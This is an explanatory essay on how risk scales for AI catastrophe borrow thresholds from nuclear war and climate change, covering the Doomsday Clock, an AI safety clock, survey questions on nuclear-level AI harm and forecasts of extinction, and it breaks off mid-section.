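# Calibrating catastrophe thresholds by analogy to nuclear and climate risk

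## Reference events on risk scales, and why nuclear war and climate change are chosen

The Doomsday Clock is a clock face on which midnight stands for the end of civilisation at human hands. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in Chicago in 1945 by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, put it on a cover in 1947 to warn about nuclear weapons. It is probably the best-known attempt to place very different dangers on one scale. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from it, as they have from reactor safety and climate science. When a technology has never caused a disaster, experts have no past cases to count, so they describe how bad or how likely a disaster might be by comparing it with familiar dangers. Whether the comparison helps depends largely on how the scale was built, and the clock is a good first case because it is simple.

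### Two clocks

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone set the Doomsday Clock for its first quarter-century, talking with people in the field and moving the hands as he saw fit. After his death in 1973, the task went to a board that now consists of nuclear, climate and technology experts. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years, and that no computer produces the number.

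Climate change became a factor in the Doomsday Clock's setting in 2007, when the board moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to five and declared the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. Bronson quotes the phrase in an essay for Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication. It is a plain example of the usual practice of describing a danger whose size is hard to state as nearly equal to nuclear war. Bronson counts the decision among the organisation's most controversial, and she concedes that the comparison is difficult because climate change works over decades and a nuclear exchange over minutes.

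The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now considers biological threats and AI, as well as nuclear war and climate change, when it sets the Doomsday Clock. Its statement *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, record levels of carbon dioxide, the possible creation of "mirror" microbes that no natural defence would stop, and the spread of AI through armed forces and public information. On those grounds, the board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight on January 27, 2026 (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026), the closest it has ever been.

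IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, runs a similar clock for AI alone. In the launch announcement, which Electronics Media reprinted as *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, IMD said the clock was based on the Doomsday Clock and set it at 29 minutes to midnight. A year later, in September 2025, it stood at 20 minutes after a single four-minute move (IMD, 2025). IMD moved it to 18 in March 2026, where it still stands (IMD, 2026). According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the school's staff monitor more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds for changes in what AI systems can do and how governments regulate them, and they add expert opinion.

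Nobody can say how much danger a minute represents on either clock. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the 1947 cover, chose seven minutes because "it looked good to my eye". *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a sceptical Scientific American article from early 2016, quotes her remark and estimates that one minute could represent anything from a day to a hundred years, depending on whether the threat is war or melting ice sheets. Settings from different years are just as hard to compare. The clock read seven minutes in 1947, when one country had atomic bombs, and again at the start of 2007, when the United States and Russia together held about 26,000 nuclear weapons. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the clock stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War and that the board has recently switched from minutes to seconds. Seventeen minutes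 is twelve times 85 seconds, but no rule connects that ratio to a twelvefold rise in anything.

The board's chair, the University of Chicago physicist Daniel Holz, says much the same. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira that the board sets the clock through informed discussion and consensus and that "there's no math involved". When Shapira pressed him for a probability, Holz gave a personal estimate that the chance of civilisation ending from any cause, over something like a century, is most likely 30 or 40 percent and perhaps as high as 50. He would be shocked if the true figure were below 20. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table translating clock times into probabilities, and Holz replied that he would love to and is working on a "doomsday equation". Until the Bulletin has such a conversion, another board member could attach quite different odds to the same 85 seconds.

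The times on the two clocks also can't be compared directly, because midnight means something different on each. It is the end of civilisation on the Bulletin's clock, but on IMD's it is the point at which artificial general intelligence outside human control could do significant harm, which is a much lower threshold. IMD also calls its reading symbolic. The ratio of about thirteen to one between IMD's 18 minutes and the Bulletin's 85 seconds therefore doesn't show how AI compares with the other threats on the Bulletin's list.

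*The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, published in the newsletter fasterplease, argues that the clock's hands have followed elite anxiety at least as much as danger. It points out that they moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite several nuclear near-misses. The Scientific American article had already concluded that the clock measures worry. That seems about right. The worry of well-informed people is still some evidence of danger, but outsiders cannot check it.

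### The parts of a scale

A scale that outsiders can check needs some parts that the clocks lack, starting with a clear statement of what it ranks. A *severity scale* ranks outcomes by how much harm they do, and a *likelihood scale* ranks them by how probable they are in a stated period. The clocks mix severity and likelihood. Each level of a scale is a *band*, which covers a range of severity or probability. The value at which a band begins is a *threshold*, a word also used for the value at which a rule or label applies. A *reference event* is a known event that the scale's makers place on it to show what a level means.

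*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses a typical severity scale. Its "catastrophic" band begins when a risk affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population. The more severe "existential" band covers harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The chapter's reference events for the catastrophic band are the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and, among possible future events, nuclear war.

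The choice of reference event can change where raters set a threshold, even when they haven't misread the scale. Grey and Segerie put the deaths from the 1918 pandemic at 50 to 100 million, or about 3 to 6 percent of a world population of about 1.8 billion. That is well below 10 percent, but the written threshold counts people *affected*, and the pandemic easily meets it because far more people fell ill than died. A rater who learns the threshold from the phrase "10 percent" and thinks of deaths will set it at about 800 million dead today, while one who learns it from the influenza figures will set it at perhaps half that or less.

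One remedy is to give the scale a unit. A commission of 35 experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet did so in October 2026, ranking 17 threats to human health by the years of healthy life that each could take away over the next 75 years. UA.News' *ИИ и ядерная война могут привести к вымиранию человечества к 2100 году*, a Russian-language report on the commission's work, says the commission believes that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, above all to make biological weapons, could lead to human extinction. The commission considers both improbable. Climate change is in a lower class with smoking, air pollution and a dozen others, which Kommersant's *The Lancet* (2026) describes as threats that could kill or harm more than a billion people. The unit also lets the commission estimate the effect of a change in one threat. It calculates that holding warming to about 1.8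 °C, rather than the 4.4 °C of the bad scenario, would save 1.89 billion years of healthy life. Readers can dispute that figure in a way that they cannot dispute four seconds.

### What a new scale can borrow

People who design a risk scale for a new technology can borrow several different things from an older risk, and they can easily mistake which one they have borrowed.

The most familiar use of a reference event is to indicate the size of a harm. A rater can tell from "as bad as a nuclear war" how much damage belongs in a band, but not how likely that damage is.

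Nuclear safety authorities use limits on how often a severe reactor accident may happen, and someone could propose that AI developers meet the same limit. The number carries over only if the harms are of similar size. Even if people accept a given yearly chance of an accident that ruins one region, it is not obvious that they should accept the same chance of human extinction. Anyone who borrows the limit has to address that difference.

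Other borrowings are procedures, which come without numbers. IMD adopted a clock face and the practice of moving its hands after expert discussion. AI developers can also copy the way nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident, by breaking it into a chain of smaller failures. They would still have to estimate the probabilities themselves, often for steps that nobody has observed.

### The reasons people give

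Those who borrow usually say why, and the reasons do not all support the same loan.

The most common is the lack of a historical record. Holz told Shapira that "we can't get statistics by looking at the historical data", because humanity has not yet wiped itself out. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, two researchers on global catastrophes, describe how the evidence varies by hazard. Astronomers understand asteroid impacts fairly well, from past impacts and from tracking particular asteroids. There are some estimates for nuclear winter, volcanoes and climate change, but with weaker support. For new technologies, Turchin and Denkenberger find many expert opinions, often contradictory, and little hard data.

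This is a good reason to want a stand-in, but a weaker reason to choose nuclear war, which has much the same defect. Two atomic bombs have been dropped on cities, but no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out nuclear war, so estimates of its severity depend on models and judgement, and they differ. Holz speaks of civilisation ending within an hour of the decision to launch. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told Scientific American that by some studies 50 or 100 bombs would be enough to cause a nuclear winter and mass starvation. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled such winters, considered a far larger case, in which fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. Turchin and Denkenberger quote his estimate that the chance of no human surviving would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. These views are compatible, since civilisation can end without humans going extinct.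 But a rater who reads "comparable to nuclear war" may have either outcome in mind, and the two are very far apart on any severity scale.

A second reason is the need for a common language. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that people need a way to estimate and communicate the size of catastrophes before they can discuss which ones to prevent. Bronson defends putting climate change on the clock on similar grounds. She writes that a single measure lets people ask whether humanity is at greater risk today than at earlier moments, and by the early 21st century nobody could answer that by looking at warheads alone. This argument supports any shared scale, and so favours one with defined units over one without them.

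Part of the motive is publicity, and the people involved say so openly. IMD explains that it pitches its clock to mainstream media to reach the widest audience, drive public discourse and influence policy. Scientific American's writer, who does not admire the Doomsday Clock, granted that every movement of its hand makes headlines around the world. Holz likened the power of AI to that of the atom in an American interview in September 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). Asked there about researchers who put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, he welcomed that such risks were at last being discussed worldwide. Vivid comparisons suit public warnings, but they are less clearly useful in a form that experts fill in, because they are hard to put out of mind when answering the next question.

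The final reason for choosing these events is institutional. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, argue that governments have governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Bronson similarly links nuclear weapons and climate change because both demand action by many states at once. This reason supports borrowing procedures, such as treaties and inspections, but has little to do with how large any harm is.

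The report on 凤凰网 also sets out the best-known objections to the nuclear comparison. Governments built the bomb in secret, while private companies build most AI. The physics of nuclear weapons is well understood, but even the developers of a large AI model struggle to explain why it produced a particular output. AI also has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three differences are real, but they count mainly against borrowing nuclear procedures, since it is hard to break an accident into a chain of failures without understanding the machine. They count much less against using the size of a nuclear catastrophe as a threshold, because a hundred million deaths are as bad whether a state laboratory or a company caused them.

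Climate change is useful as a comparison in a different way, because its harms vary in degree. Bronson observes that rising seas are already wiping out small low-lying communities, citing six of the Solomon Islands, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear exchange staying so local or so slow. The climate literature can therefore supply reference events for the lower bands of a scale. The comparison is less clear at the upper end. Holz agrees that climate change by itself, over the coming decades, is not on the level of a full nuclear war, but he regards it as a multiplier of other threats, because drought and migration lead to conflict, which may lead to war. He raises the same problem with AI, asking whether it would be a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe if an AI system with control over nuclear weapons misread a situation and launched them. Any scale that lists each hazard separately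 needs a rule for such cases, because counting them under both hazards would overstate the total danger.

### Colours in place of minutes

Turchin and Denkenberger's own proposal, published in *Futures* in 2018, shows what the clock would look like with some of its missing parts added. They took the format from the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger from an asteroid based on both how likely it is to hit and what it would do if it hit. As Jonn explains in *How to measure an apocalypse*, that scale runs from 0, where the chance of a collision is effectively zero, to 10, a certain collision that could threaten civilisation, and its steps pass through green, yellow and orange to red.

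The adapted scale has six colours, from white to purple. Each colour corresponds primarily to a range for the probability that a hazard causes human extinction within the next 100 years, though a rater may adjust the colour for severity and other factors. Turchin and Denkenberger recommend ranges two orders of magnitude wide because the evidence seldom supports anything finer and the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. They cite a survey that put the chance of extinction this century at 19 percent as an example of meaningless precision. An asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25 percent chance.

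Turchin and Denkenberger place disasters smaller than extinction on the scale by estimating the chance that they lead to it. They give any global catastrophe, which by the definition they adopt kills at least a billion people or about a tenth of humanity, at least a 1 in 100 chance of leading to extinction, and a collapse of civilisation a 1 in 10 chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war of that size has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. Its contribution to extinction risk is then at least 0.1 percent, or 1 percent if the war would also bring down civilisation. Nuclear war's position on the scale therefore depends in good part on a judgement about what happens after the war. A tenfold change in that judgement could move it across a threshold, depending on where in its band it started.

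| | Doomsday Clock | Turchin and Denkenberger's scale |
|---|---|---|
| What a level means | no defined quantity | mainly a range of probabilities for human extinction |
| Period | none stated | the next 100 years |
| AI | part of one combined setting | red |
| Full-scale nuclear war | part of one combined setting | orange |
| Global warming | part of one combined setting | yellow |

Turchin and Denkenberger's scale rates asteroids green. Its main advantage over the Doomsday Clock is that it rates AI, nuclear war and warming separately, which commits Turchin and Denkenberger to an ordering that others can dispute. The Lancet commission's ranking, for example, puts AI misuse and nuclear war in the same class, with climate change below both. The two rankings measure different things, so this hardly refutes Turchin and Denkenberger's ordering, but readers can see where the two differ.

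The scale uses colours as the astronomers' Torino scale does, but it lacks comparable data. An asteroid's colour is based on its calculated orbit, while AI's red rating comes from expert opinion. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that opinions on AI range from "inevitable" to "impossible", which is too wide a range to fit in any band spanning two orders of magnitude. Because the colours look the same, a reader who knows the Torino scale may well trust AI's red rating more than the evidence justifies.

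### When a comparison pulls

The worry about all such comparisons goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65, so a meaningless difference of 55 points shifted the median by 20 points. This is the *anchoring effect*, in which a number or example seen beforehand influences a later estimate even when it is uninformative. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

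The anchoring effect has held up better than many findings in psychology, with some qualifications. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a later anchoring study with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a larger effect than the original. In that study, however, the numbers gave participants true information they could reasonably use. Some learned that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles, others that it is less than 6,000. Numbers that people merely come across seem to have far less effect. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, repeated experiments in which people had expected to pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, and could not reproduce the difference. A reference event on a rating form is more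 like the number on the wheel than the number in a restaurant's name, because the rater has to compare something with it.

The number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, so any movement towards it was a mistake, but "nuclear war between major nuclear powers" does have a bearing on what "catastrophic" means. If two experts have different harms in mind and the example brings them to the same one, their answers ought to change. The same words might also lead an expert to think AI more dangerous than before simply because nuclear war is frightening, and that change would be an error. Both changes look the same in the estimates. An AI severity table with nuclear war in its top band, or example odds printed above a question about human extinction, may have either effect or both. Whether a reference event informs a judgement or only shifts it therefore has to be settled case by case.

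## A survey question that used nuclear war as its threshold

From May to June 2022, a group of American researchers polled their colleagues in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science behind today's chatbots. One question in the poll, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, was whether AI might do as much damage as a nuclear war. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. Newspapers picked out one number, 36 percent, and people have quoted it ever since as a measure of how many AI researchers fear a catastrophe.

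The survey asked respondents whether they found it "plausible" that AI or machine learning systems could, through their decisions, bring about a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option and told people to pick a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. Anyone who could not choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer.

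Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed with the statement. Although 480 people completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who reported at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who met that condition. Fewer than one in five declined to take a side on any given question, so roughly 95 to 120 people agreed, fewer than most reports of the figure suggest. Most respondents lived in the United States, and Asia was badly underrepresented.

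Women (46 percent) and people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in the field (53 percent) agreed more often than the sample as a whole. Michael and colleagues suggest that both groups are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately. That may be right, but nobody asked respondents for their reasons. The groups were also small, with 81 women and 85 minority respondents, and the correlation between minority membership and agreement was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect.

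Respondents also had to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, which is why the poll is called a metasurvey. Their average guess for the nuclear statement was 37 percent, which was almost exactly right. They did much worse on some other statements. For example, they expected 47 percent to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. NLP researchers apparently knew how many of their colleagues accepted the nuclear comparison. But they could have predicted this without knowing how their colleagues interpreted the statement, which could mean several things.

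### Three judgements in one answer

Respondents had to decide how bad an all-out nuclear war would be, how likely something must be to count as "plausible", and which disasters count as the result of AI decisions, but the survey recorded a single answer for all three judgments.

Michael and colleagues concede that some people read "plausible" as merely possible and others as likely, and that the difference is great when the subject is a global catastrophe. The responses give some indirect evidence of which reading was common. Among respondents who expected the field's future effect on the world to be good, 32 percent agreed with the nuclear statement, compared with 60 percent of those who did not expect a good effect. Michael and colleagues suggest that the optimists who agreed either did not take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh the risk.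 The first explanation seems more believable for most of them, because it would be odd to call a field good for the world on balance while thinking it likely to cause something as bad as a nuclear war.

Respondents' comments show how differently they understood the part about causes. Some called it ridiculous that AI would start a nuclear war, since nobody would ever hand it the "big red button". Others thought an AI system that supplied only one minor indicator could set off a catastrophe by making a mistake at a tense moment. Both groups took the nuclear war in the statement as a suggestion of what might happen, but it was meant to specify how bad the outcome had to be. Respondents who imagined a mistaken launch had no need to compare its severity with that of a nuclear war, because they were already imagining one.

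Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions. They traced any such "decision" back to the people who choose the training data, the system's design and the tests, and who decide whether to deploy it. Someone who strictly holds this view could disagree with the statement and still be very worried about AI. So could someone who mainly fears that people will use AI to build a biological weapon, since people would be making that decision. The Lancet commission put this danger in its top class.

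### Why the authors think 36 percent is too low

Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 percent understates the share of researchers who are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects.

The share of respondents who think some serious harm is plausible is probably above 36 percent. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible must also think a lesser disaster is plausible, and a lower threshold would add the people who complained about the original one. But 36 percent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the share who expect a catastrophe on that scale. It includes people who were nearly undecided and chose "weakly agree" because the instructions told them to choose something, and anyone who meant only that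 such a catastrophe could not be ruled out.

Michael and colleagues raise two further doubts about their own question. An event as extreme as all-out nuclear war may lie so far outside what respondents normally think about that they cannot give a well-calibrated answer. Respondents also probably answered quickly, so they may have swapped a hard question for an easier one. Someone who could not compare AI with a nuclear war might have answered whether AI seemed dangerous instead. Michael and colleagues therefore advise reading all the results as partly belief and partly a signal of which side respondents take in a known argument.

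### How "plausible" became "will"

Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for their charts, and this one was labelled "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Most newspaper readers saw little besides this label, although the first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that respondents never saw it.

The label reached the press through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report used the short labels in its chart and stated in the text beside it that 36 percent "feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". This wording omitted "plausible" and the explicit comparison to an all-out war.

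Journalists then made the claim stronger. In Fortune's *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, Bove (2023) described the 36 percent as "warning" of such an outcome. On the same day, in Fox News's *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) described their agreement as a prediction, though she also reported that more researchers had disagreed than agreed. The trade publication Electronic Specifier made the strongest claim in *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*. Relaying material from Atlas VPN, it reported that more than a third of experts "believe that AI will cause" such a catastrophe within this century.

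Koberg and Electronic Specifier also printed a weaker version of the statement, beginning "It is possible" where respondents had read "It is plausible". Each article therefore overstated the result in its headline or opening sentence, but its quotation understated what respondents had agreed to.

Several outlets also misattributed the survey. Futurism said that Stanford's institute had conducted it, although it usefully cautioned that the question covered decisions by AI and not human misuse. The Jerusalem Post shared some respondents' confusion, asking how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe and remarking that the survey did not exactly explain this. No explanation was needed, because the question used nuclear war only to set the level of harm.

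### How many deaths the threshold stands for

Even a respondent who understood all of this needed some idea of what an all-out nuclear war would do. Researchers disagree widely about that, mostly because they disagree about how severe the resulting famine would be.

The best-known estimates come from *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, Nature Food, 2022). They start from the smoke that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. A climate model calculates how each amount of smoke would change temperature, rainfall and light. Other models calculate the resulting losses of crops and fish, and the last step compares the remaining calories in each country with what its people need. The paper covers several possible wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. The war between the United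 States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air, the same amount Oman considered when he estimated the chance of human extinction.

| War | Killed directly | Without enough food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

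In every row, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill, and most of the people at risk of famine live in countries that no bomb has hit. The famine figures are the ones that critics dispute.

Some researchers doubt that much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 small weapons. It found that most of the soot would stay too low to last, and so would not cool the planet much. Robock and other researchers on nuclear winter replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. The disagreement matters because most of the right-hand column depends on soot reaching the upper atmosphere.

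Others question the assumptions about what happens after harvests fail. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers have little chance to adapt. Denkenberger, whose colour scale appeared earlier, has argued for years that survivors could feed themselves on foods that need little or no sunlight, if governments prepared for it. The models also leave out some things that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The 5.3 billion figure is unlikely to be exactly right, but it's hard to say whether it's too high or too low.

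A respondent to the Metasurvey could have had any of these numbers in mind, or none. The word "all-out" ought to exclude a war between India and Pakistan, which leaves the bottom row. In that row, the threshold is 360 million deaths for someone who thinks only of the explosions and 5.3 billion, about 15 times as many, for someone who accepts the famine estimate. If a few respondents thought of a small regional war and its direct deaths, the thresholds range from 27 million to 5.3 billion, a factor of nearly 200.

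Suppose two researchers both think it plausible that AI decisions will kill a billion people this century, and implausible that they will kill more. One thinks of nuclear war in terms of its explosions, and she should agree with the statement, since a billion deaths is almost three times her threshold. The other has read Xia and colleagues, and he should disagree, since a billion is less than a fifth of his threshold. The survey would record a disagreement about AI, even though the two disagree only about nuclear winter.

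Whether the same war meets the written thresholds on other scales also depends on which deaths a rater counts. Grey and Segerie's "catastrophic" band begins at the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. The toll of an all-out war falls short of that number if the rater counts only deaths from the explosions, but is more than six times as high as the threshold if the rater adds the famine. Some people do not measure nuclear war in deaths at all. For Holz and the makers of the Doomsday Clock, the important loss is civilisation, and a respondent who agrees might reject a comparison with a disaster that killed as many people but left governments and industry standing.

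### How likely a nuclear war is

The statement used nuclear war to fix a level of severity, so the probability of nuclear war shouldn't have affected answers, but it could have in two ways. Respondents deciding whether an AI catastrophe is "plausible" may have compared its plausibility with that of the nuclear war they had just read about. Respondents who imagined AI setting off a nuclear war could not consistently rate that as more likely than nuclear war from all causes.

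Experts don't agree on that chance either. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), the American senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely a nuclear attack was somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29 percent. No attack came, though that alone doesn't prove them wrong. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a far more destructive event, in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at about 5 percent, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, put it at about 1 percent.

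Neither survey asked about an all-out war. Lugar's specialists could count a single terrorist bomb, and the other survey's threshold of 10 million deaths is well below every figure in the table above. Anyone who accepts the 5 percent estimate must therefore put the probability of an all-out war by 2045 at 5 percent or less.

A hypothetical respondent might think that one in ten such nuclear catastrophes would result from an AI system's mistake. The chance of an AI-caused nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would then be 0.5 percent using the experts' figure and 0.1 percent using the superforecasters', a fivefold difference. The survey left each respondent to judge whether either chance was "plausible".

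### A statement that sets no threshold

A second, more famous sentence about AI also mentions nuclear war, but as another global priority rather than as a threshold. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It states that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

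The harm in this sentence is extinction, which needs no reference event to explain it. Nuclear war and pandemics are mentioned only to show how much attention the risk deserves. Signatories therefore did not have to believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or that its worst outcome is plausible in any particular sense. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50 percent can sign, and so can one who puts it at 1 percent, because a 1 percent chance of losing everyone may well deserve attention. The statement is compatible with almost the whole range of prominent researchers' estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports as running from effectively zero to 99 percent.

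This also means someone could accept either sentence and reject the other. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely but worth preventing could sign the 2023 statement and disagree with the Metasurvey's. A person who finds a nuclear-scale disaster plausible but thinks governments have more urgent things to do could agree with the Metasurvey's and decline to sign the 2023 statement.

A recent survey shows that people's agreement with the Center for AI Safety's priority sentence is a poor guide to how probable they think catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the survey, which was taken at a Harvard book event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It,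 Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question asked whether they agreed with the priority sentence, quoted word for word. Another asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

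Agreement with the sentence rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent after it. Over the same hour, the median probability rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Before the talk, 43 percent of the audience put the probability below 40 percent, so more than a third must have given a figure that low and still agreed about the priority. Agreement started so close to its maximum that it could rise very little, so the change in the audience's views showed up mainly in the answers to the probability question.

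The respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and the speaker had co-written the survey, so the levels of their estimates are a poor guide to what other people think. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and also that people may have felt pressure to raise their answers after hearing the talk. Of the ten respondents who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

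The shared wording allows a comparison with other groups. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the sentence, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The gap could reflect different views of AI or different views of what else belongs on a list of global priorities, and the answers do not separate the two.

### Whether such questions are worth asking

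The Metasurvey's question is defensible. It was one of 32 statements in a survey that busy people filled in for a $10 donation to charity, and a more exact version would have taken more of their time. Many people who would refuse to give a probability of catastrophe will say whether they agree with a sentence. Nearly everyone knows that an all-out nuclear war would be terrible, but few have a feel for the difference between 300 million deaths and 3 billion. Estimates of deaths from famine differ, but anyone who took "all-out" seriously was thinking of at least hundreds of millions of deaths, so those who agreed with the statement were accepting that something enormous could happen. The question was good enough for a rough check on how common such fears were, and the answers showed that more than a handful of people held them in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

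The 36 percent cannot be read as a probability, because no respondent gave one. If a later survey found 50 percent, the rise might reflect changed views of AI, or changed views of nuclear war after news about Russia and the United States or a new paper on soot. Comparing groups is risky for the same reason. Women may have agreed more often because they were more worried about AI or because they imagined a less destructive war, and the data fit both explanations.

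Much of this could be fixed easily. The researchers could have kept the nuclear comparison and added a death toll, such as "at least 500 million people". They could have asked for a probability instead of agreement about what is plausible, and put misuse and accidents in separate questions. That would turn one item into three or four, and adding numbers would create a problem the original avoided, because numbers can have their own anchoring effect, especially when respondents have little else to go on.

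## How example odds changed estimates of human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked members of the public how likely humanity is to be extinct by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When people from the same sample first read a list of events with known odds and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. FRI reports both medians in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

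### The tournament behind the surveys

FRI ran the surveys alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to Williams's summary of part of the results for FRI, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, and the others on biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later joined teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. FRI paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. For the questions about 2100, it also paid people for predicting one another's answers, though its main figures are participants' own estimates, which were not rewarded.

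The tournament distinguished extinction from a "catastrophe" that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and superforecasters put it at 9 percent. These estimates were fairly close, but the two groups were further apart on extinction.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
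|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts in the relevant field | 6% | 3% |
| Public, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, answering "1 in X" after reading examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About half of them dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Some 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction from AI is a common concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

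Exchanging arguments changed fairly few forecasters' minds. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. Months later, after they had exchanged arguments, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even these changes, since AI was in the news at the time. By contrast, the public's median for the same risk fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, after people read a list of ten example odds.

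### One sample, two medians

The first public survey had 912 respondents, all college graduates and mostly from Britain and the United States. FRI recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and asked them some of the tournament's questions. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger says he first wondered whether FRI had learned anything from the tournament that it could not have learned from random people on the internet.

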